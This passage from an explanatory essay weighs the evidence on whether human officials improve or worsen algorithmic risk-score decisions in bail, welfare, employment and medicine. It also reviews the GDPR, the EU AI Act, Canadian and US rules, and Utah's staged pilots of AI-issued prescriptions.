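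The tool had no information about the gun, but Judge Garcia did not show how much the gun added to the man's risk. New York's judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so an official can sincerely cite a missing fact and still make a common mistake.

In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, and 79 per cent said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. Some judges may therefore follow advice they doubt. But "often" is vague and can hide a large difference in how often judges follow recommendations to release and recommendations to detain, as in the mid-Atlantic city.

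### Overrides before the judge sees the score

In many American courts, a pretrial officer completes the risk form and writes a report for the judge. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people about this work and visited eight jurisdictions. Twenty-six of the people interviewed were supervisors or data analysts across 11 states. The other 48 were in Virginia, and most of them were pretrial officers or supervisors.

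Virginia's officers can override the tool's recommendation if they write a justification, but state guidelines say they should do so in no more than 15 per cent of cases. They also have less visible methods, and one officer described changing the answers on employment and drug use when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, then keeping the change if it seemed legitimate. The definitions are loose enough to allow this, and two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether someone had to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed.

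Riley classifies overrides by four attributes: formality (whether rules or conventions govern them), traceability (whether they leave a record), observability (who can see them) and enforceability (whether they break an explicit rule). The table shows these attributes for three of the practices she describes.

| What the officer does | Formal? | Recorded? | Who sees it? | Against the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
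| Overrides the recommendation and writes a justification | Yes | Yes | The court | Only above the 15 per cent limit |
| Leaves the recommendation but adds remarks for or against release | Partly | Yes, but not as an override | The court | No |
| Changes a borderline answer to get a different recommendation | No | Only as an ordinary answer | Usually nobody else | Often unclear, because definitions are loose |

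Suppose an officer disagrees with 25 recommendations out of 100. She formally overrides 15, adds remarks in five cases and changes answers in the other five, so that she and the tool appear to agree. Her official override rate is 15 per cent. A limit on overrides can lead officials to hide some of them instead of dropping their weakest objections.

The officers' reasons varied. One wanted homeless people who used heroin every day to stay in jail for their own safety, which the tool does not consider. Others wanted to avoid blame. One officer always recommended against bond for people charged with rape, so that nobody could blame the pretrial office if the judge released someone who then committed rape. "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me," the officer said. A judge may mistake such a recommendation, based only on the charge, for one based on knowledge of the defendant.

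Staff can also prevent a score from being produced. Some officers suspected jail guards of falsely reporting that defendants had declined an interview, to avoid arranging one. Without the interview there was no score, and a judge could take the missing score as a sign that the defendant had refused to cooperate.

### Why Polish clerks rarely objected

Research on over-reliance has focused on the limits of people's attention and reasoning. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) studied the profiling tool used in Polish job centres and traced the quality of clerks' oversight to four other influences: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's earlier study, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, contains examples that seem to fit each of the four.

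The law did not say how clerks should assign people to profiles, so clerks had no legal standard for calling a result wrong. The organisation also gave them little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes. Some counsellors assumed that people in the third profile had registered only for health insurance, and were glad to spend less time on them. The technology discouraged changes by requiring a written justification and warning clerks that it recorded every change.

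Almost half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but overall they changed fewer than one in 100 profiles. Many were therefore willing to overrule the tool, but only in exceptional cases.

Clerks could also influence the result through the answers they entered. The tool's list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so for homeless clients one counsellor chose "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills instead. Another strategy was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score. Homelessness was a relevant fact, but clerks who responded to it by placing someone in the third profile cut that person off from most of the help on offer.

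### What child protection workers say as they decide

People may misremember their reasons by the time of an interview. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, avoided this problem by analysing word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors, or lacked context. They seldom changed a decision to match a score, but they showed no opposition in principle to using the scores.

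This matches the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, in which the score seemed to improve decisions even though workers did not follow it. Workers who argue against a score in a transcript may therefore still have benefited from it. The two studies may overlap, since Douglas County also ran a randomised trial of its tool.

Snow (2020) found in a small study of children's services that more than a third of practitioners ignored their tool and that very few deferred to it.

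### Whether the stated reasons match the records

Some of these reasons could make a decision better, while others could do so only by luck.

| Reason for following or overruling | Could it improve the decision? | What the measured results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The tool lacks a fact | Yes, if the fact is strong enough evidence | Stronger judges in the mid-Atlantic city added useful information, but weaker judges added noise |
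| The tool has a known flaw | Yes, if the official corrects it in the right direction | Allegheny's workers partly made up for faulty scores but still followed most mistaken flags |
| The tool leaves out an aim | Yes, if the official is entitled to pursue it | Virginia's judges spared many young offenders whom the tool would have sent to prison |
| Fear of blame | No | Before elections, judges followed more recommendations to detain, but misconduct hardly changed |
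| Workload | No | Spanish police relied more on the automatic score when they were busier |
| Habit or general distrust | No | In the fact-checking experiment, distrust cost little accuracy compared with overconfidence |

Officials often act in line with the reasons they give, but those reasons aren't necessarily good. Experienced judges in Pennsylvania often said that a risk tool might help younger colleagues but they didn't need one themselves. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found a similar pattern at a child abuse hotline, where senior workers' decisions matched the scores less closely than newer workers' did. But Angelova and colleagues found that experience made no clear difference to whether a judge did better than the algorithm.

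Judges' stated reasons are harder to reconcile with records of their decisions when it comes to race. Some Pennsylvania judges distrusted risk tools because of racial bias. Yet Pruss cites research showing that Kentucky's judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, the defendant's race, age, employment and marital status helped predict when judges would depart from the tool's advice, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Judges may not notice such a pattern in their own decisions, or may not want to admit it. In the survey by Angelova and colleagues, however, the weaker judges did say they gave race more weight.

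Interviews are the best evidence of motives and workarounds, but they can't show whether the resulting decisions were better. An agency could find out more by recording the reason for each overruling at the time and later comparing how often each kind of reason led to a good result. Officials who feared blame might still write down a more respectable reason than the real one.

### What the people being judged want

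The review by Qin and colleagues, described earlier, found that people generally prefer a human when they want personal treatment or doubt that AI is more capable. Two members of a Pennsylvania group that campaigns against life imprisonment, one formerly in prison, helped Pruss plan her interviews. One feared that the tool would lead judges to ignore people's circumstances, and said, "There must be individualization." The sentencing commission also received more than 100 public statements about the tool, most strongly negative, but people who send such statements are rarely typical of the public.

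People can want a human to make a decision without wanting that person to be able to overrule a score. A defendant with a high score has a reason to want a judge who can reject it, but one with a low score may prefer that the judge follow it. Researchers who ask only whether a person should have the final say will miss this difference.

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) examines how the arrangement of decision-makers affects whether the people concerned think a decision is fair. It defines human intervention as requiring someone with the competence and authority to change the machine's output. Poland's clerks had the authority, but they had only about five minutes for each interview, which left little chance to use it well.

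People can ask for a human decision only if they know that a machine is involved. One unemployed person whom Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed had been profiled but did not know which profile the job centre had assigned, or what the profiles were. The scheme had no appeal process of its own, though AlgorithmWatch reports that many unemployed people complained about their results under administrative law.

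## Legal rules and moral arguments for a human final say

Most of the evidence so far is about whether people improve a machine's decisions. Many people believe that a person should have the final say over someone's liberty, health or children even if that person doesn't make the decisions any better. Laws that require a human decision-maker rest partly on that belief.

### Someone to answer for the decision

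One argument for giving a person the final say is that if software decided alone, nobody would have to answer for the decision. Lawyers can ask a judge why she jailed their client, a higher court can reverse her, and in some places voters can remove her, but none of these checks works on a system that scores defendants.

But a person can be blamed for a decision she had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its errors, protecting the organisations behind it.

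Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies, who chose to use the system, were more responsible than the officers.

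The officers could have checked the match, so they deserved some of the blame. Poland's job centre clerks had about five minutes for each interview, so they had much less chance to find a mistake. The argument from responsibility therefore supports a human final say only if the person has the time, information and authority to decide differently. Otherwise it better supports holding the agency responsible. A company can also accept responsibility for what its machine does, as British law will require for self-driving cars.

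### Reasons and a hearing

Someone who may lose her liberty or her children is owed reasons for the decision and a chance to reply. Her reply may change the outcome, and many people also value a hearing as a form of respect. Green cites the philosophical argument that individual justice needs human judgement wherever a decision involves ethics and context, because an algorithm can apply only the rules it already has. He also cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising.

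Real hearings often fall well short of this ideal. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail hearings lasted less than five minutes and judges had generally decided beforehand. The outcome also depends on the judge. Anwar and colleagues found that judges who often followed release recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom followed them. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime, the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city detained more people for several shifts. A defendant jailed for that reason has not received individual justice, even though a human decided his case.

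Judges also do not always give their real reasons. Some judges Esthappan interviewed cited a score to justify a decision they had already made. A published points system at least shows exactly which facts counted against someone, although a commercial tool's method may be secret.

A hearing could also come after an automatic decision, as an appeal to an official who can reverse it. This would preserve the right to reply and save human effort in cases that nobody disputes. But Green stresses that people must ask for the review after the decision has harmed them, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. A defendant who waits three days in jail for an appeal may lose his job even if he wins.

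### Contested values and unforeseen facts

Eric Alston and William Lehr argue in *On (Human) Adjudication* that some cases need a human judge no matter how capable AI becomes. In their summary, reproduced in Solum's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), they name three kinds of hard case.

- **Novelty.** Social or technological change produces facts that the law did not anticipate. The first court to consider telephone tapping had to decide whether it was a "search" when nobody had entered the house.
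- **Imprecision.** Everyone agrees on the facts, but the legal standard doesn't settle the result. A court may know exactly how someone drove and still have to decide whether he took reasonable care.
- **Incommensurability.** The court must weigh interests that have no common measure, such as a free press and a fair trial.

Alston and Lehr argue that software can weigh evidence only against values someone has already chosen, but in hard cases the court must decide what those values are. They accept that AI can help in routine cases and can limit bias and noise in a wider range of cases.

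A current language model can write a plausible judgment in any of these cases, and a human judge also brings values that she formed earlier, so it is doubtful that only a human can decide them. The argument for a human final say is stronger if it concerns authority. A society can choose its judges, argue with them and replace them. It has given no machine the right to settle disputes about its values, and better software would not create that right.

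Alston and Lehr also point out that automation moves the political choice from the courtroom to the people who design and govern the system. That could be an improvement, because if a legislature openly decides how bad needless detention is compared with a preventable crime, every defendant faces the same threshold, whichever judge hears the case.

Someone also has to decide which cases are hard. Most bail hearings and hotline calls raise no new question of principle, but officials who are free to label any case as hard may do so as readily as Meehl's clinicians found "broken-leg" exceptions to statistical predictions.

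### Whether a judge may delegate

Constitutions and statutes specify who may exercise judicial power. A judge can't let her clerk decide a case, and on this view she can't let a software company decide it either. French law has long barred courts from basing a decision that assesses someone's behaviour on automated processing designed to evaluate their personality.

However, legislatures often limit judges' choices, for example with mandatory sentences. Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants on set criteria without involving a judge. If a body with the right authority adopts a rule in public, applying the rule by computer doesn't transfer power to anyone else. The objection is much stronger when a vendor chooses the threshold or keeps the method secret.

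A judge who approves every recommendation without reading it has effectively delegated the decision, so requiring a human signature may not be enough to keep the decision with a person. Poland's Constitutional Court objected that the government, rather than parliament, had chosen the data for profiling the unemployed, which more careful checking by clerks would not have fixed.

### The wrong of a worse decision

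If the person with final authority makes worse decisions than the machine, that harms other people. A person whom a judge jails needlessly is wronged, and so is the victim of an attack that a better decision would have prevented.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that, compared with following the tool at the same release rate, the judges' choices led to about 20 more people in every 1,000 missing court or being arrested. Some of those 20 only missed a court date, but others were arrested for crimes that may have had victims.

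Where people decide less well than the machine, the moral arguments for giving them the final say would have to justify the worse decisions. A careful hearing, at which the defendant can correct a mistake in his record and hear the judge's reasons, might justify them. A five-minute video call with a judge who has already decided doesn't seem enough. Where people decide at least as well as the machine, even a modest moral argument is enough.

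### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A separate directive places similar limits on police and other criminal law enforcement agencies.

The right has three exceptions. An organisation may make a decision without human involvement if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention afterwards, express her point of view and contest the decision.

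Under official European guidance, which Green quotes, a decision counts as "solely" automated unless human involvement is more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to some organisations that only supply scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had calculated a probability and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the borrower would have had little protection, because the bank didn't know how the score had been calculated and SCHUFA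 would not have had to explain it to her.

The ruling makes officials' actual behaviour legally important, because an agency can't avoid Article 22 just by giving someone the formal power to disagree. But the court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and the rate of agreement is a poor guide because an official may reach the same decision without the score. The judge in Dane County made the same choice as the formula in 70 per cent of cases in which she had not seen its recommendation. Showing that an official draws strongly on a score requires knowing what she would have decided without it, which an agency could find out by withholding the score in a random sample of cases.

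### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has more detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in policing, migration, essential services and the courts. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
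- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows some exceptions for police and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

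These are better conditions than Poland's clerks had, but being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Article 14 also sets no standard for how many of the machine's errors the overseers must catch.

The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them in July, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in the justice system, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products covered by EU safety law. The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level" of knowledge about AI, but now they only have to support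 staff in developing that knowledge.

Many public agencies will have even longer to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court that buys a risk tool in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applies.

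### Canada's directive and the Loomis case

Canada's rules on human involvement depend on the stakes. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal agencies, has four impact levels, ranging from brief, easily reversed effects to permanent ones. At the lower two levels, software may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, the version that Green examined requires people to intervene at specific points, and "the final decision must be made by a human". The level depends on how much harm a decision could do, not on whether people decide better than software. Canada may therefore require a human decision where humans do worst, although errors at these levels are also the hardest to undo, which is a reason to be cautious about machines as well.

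In the United States, the best-known ruling concerns Eric Loomis. In 2013 he pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Police had linked the car to a shooting. The judge mentioned Loomis's high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a secret formula and that the score described a group of people rather than him.

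The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 2016 but limited how judges may use the score:

- They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.
- They may consider it when deciding whether he can live safely in the community under supervision, but it can't be the deciding factor.
- They must give other reasons that support the sentence independently.
- The report containing the score must list warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

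Green thinks the court contradicted itself. It accepted the use of COMPAS partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may only confirm what the judge would have done anyway. The contradiction is only partial, because the court let the score count as one factor in decisions about supervision. Still, a judge can hardly know what sentence she would have given without the score, since seeing one can lead people to give risk more weight. The warnings don't solve this problem, because a judge who reads that the tool may be biased still doesn't learn how to adjust a particular defendant's score.

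### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they require.

| Approach | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that software makes alone | 20 | GDPR |
| Emphasise that officials keep their discretion | 14 | Canada's directive, Loomis |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition |

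Green argues that all three approaches to human oversight assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, which research contradicts. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to satisfy, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. Discretion gives officials a real choice, but they tend to use it badly. The texts that call for meaningful oversight don't define it, but they suggest that overseers should have authority to disagree, understand the system and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that most officials already have the authority, that explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and that people who use a tool tend to focus on whatever it emphasises.

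Some of the guidance goes further and suggests that the law should treat decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This creates a bad incentive, because an agency that wanted to look independent could pass such a test by overruling recommendations at random. By the arithmetic given at the start, an official whose tool is right 97 per cent of the time can't overrule more than 6 per cent of its recommendations without making fewer correct decisions than if they had followed them all.

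Green also objects that human oversight makes bad tools seem acceptable. The Austrian employment service has praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. An agency can thus take credit for the software's successes while blaming staff for its failures.

Spatola (2026) similarly argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that recent American policy risks confusing human presence with human judgement. In his research, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

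### Institutional oversight

Green does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone. He proposes requiring agencies to justify a tool before using it, through a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight.

First, the agency writes a report on whether the tool is appropriate. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software was. Whether other uses are appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake.

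| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm less trustworthy** | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| **Algorithm more trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

Where the table lists "mainly or only people", an algorithm may be used only if rigorous research shows that it helps. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the report must also contain evidence that they can do so. Green suggests running tests first with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the tool, and monitoring the results once it is in use.

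In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, as American agencies already do for new regulations.

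This approach deals with several of the moral objections better than giving individual officials a veto. The people who choose the tool have to answer for it, and an accountable body rather than a vendor approves its aims. But the approach doesn't give the person affected a hearing, so it can't replace every form of human review.

### How the claim fares against the trials

The trials that favour human discretion came out after Green's survey, and they don't fit a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. In Dane County, the judge did at least as well as the formula would have. Colorado's child protection workers, using a score, probably did at least as well as the score alone would have. Green already knew of one exception, the study in which Allegheny County's workers partly made up for faulty scores.

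These results are limited because the Dane County formula was easy to beat and the Colorado result depends on a few badly harmed children. In Colorado and Allegheny, the workers also knew what the caller had alleged, which is the kind of private information that justifies overruling. None of these studies shows that officials can reliably find an accurate tool's errors when they see only the facts it already uses. The mid-Atlantic judges and the doctors who read the same images as the AI mostly failed to do this.

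So Green's claim is true in some conditions and false in others. This doesn't undermine his proposal, which only requires governments to test whether oversight works rather than assume it does. The Dane County and Colorado trials are good examples of the evidence he wants.

His preferred tests are less convincing. Most laboratory tests leave out private information, so they would have missed whatever the Colorado workers gained from hearing the allegation, and could lead an agency to reject a form of oversight that works. Introducing the tool in a random half of real cases, as Dane County did, is a fairer test, but it exposes people to the tool before anyone knows whether it helps.

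Green also puts the burden of proof on the algorithm and leaves officials' existing decisions untested. Under his table, the answer depends almost entirely on how much discretion a decision needs. If bail is purely a prediction problem, as it nearly is where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, a trustworthy tool should mostly determine the decision. Green thinks bail judges must also balance other factors, which would leave the decision mainly to people. If a city's judges do worse than its tool, leaving the decision to them also harms people.

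### Utah's pilots

Utah has begun to vary the amount of human review with the evidence. Since 2024 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to agree with a regulator to relax a state rule temporarily for one company. In October 2026 the state began a pilot with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). An AI system from Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face and the patient's questionnaire answers, and can prescribe a cream or gel for acne.

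The state's rules in the table come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the company's account comes from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | Human review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
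| After that | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a stricter schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, at least 95 per cent agreement between the AI and physicians, and no serious adverse events. The system must also not have missed any "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18 that require it to block a case or pass it to a human. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and every prescription then needs a physician's approval until further notice. Patients can ask for a physician at any time without paying extra.

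This resembles selective automation because the machine handles only a narrow group of low-risk cases. However, the state loosens control in steps instead of relying on the machine's confidence. It also differs from Canada's approach, in which the stakes alone determine whether a human must decide.

The evidence at each step is fairly thin. If no serious adverse event occurs among 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. If physicians would approve 92 per cent of an AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would have about an 18 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent agreement on 100 prescriptions. Evidence this thin may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but it would not be for decisions about jail.

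Agreement also doesn't show whether the AI is right. Physicians who see the AI's prescription before forming their own view may anchor on it, which would inflate the figure. An AI that was better than the physicians would also score lower for correcting them. The state could get a better measure by having some physicians prescribe without seeing the AI's answer and comparing how patients' skin responds.

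An earlier Utah pilot shows that staged review doesn't settle every dispute. Since late 2025, an AI from the company Doctronic has assessed requests to renew prescriptions. In the first five months it recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has begun an independent review. An early official update, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's analyses rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and the physicians as minor to moderate. The state did not yet have strong evidence that patients benefited.

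In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board called for the Doctronic pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused in a letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. Green warns about this kind of reassurance, although here the physicians did have to approve each prescription, and the state was recording how often they refused.

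A pharmacy expert told Drug Topics (2026) that in later phases of that pilot the AI will decide alone, but one of the company's physicians will still appear as the prescriber. Utah requires a physician of record in the acne pilot too. The physician may therefore have to answer for a prescription she never saw, much like the people in Elish's account. The state does prevent the company from leaving all the cost to her. The company must insure itself against the AI's mistakes or set aside money to cover them, and it can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability broadly for medical harm.
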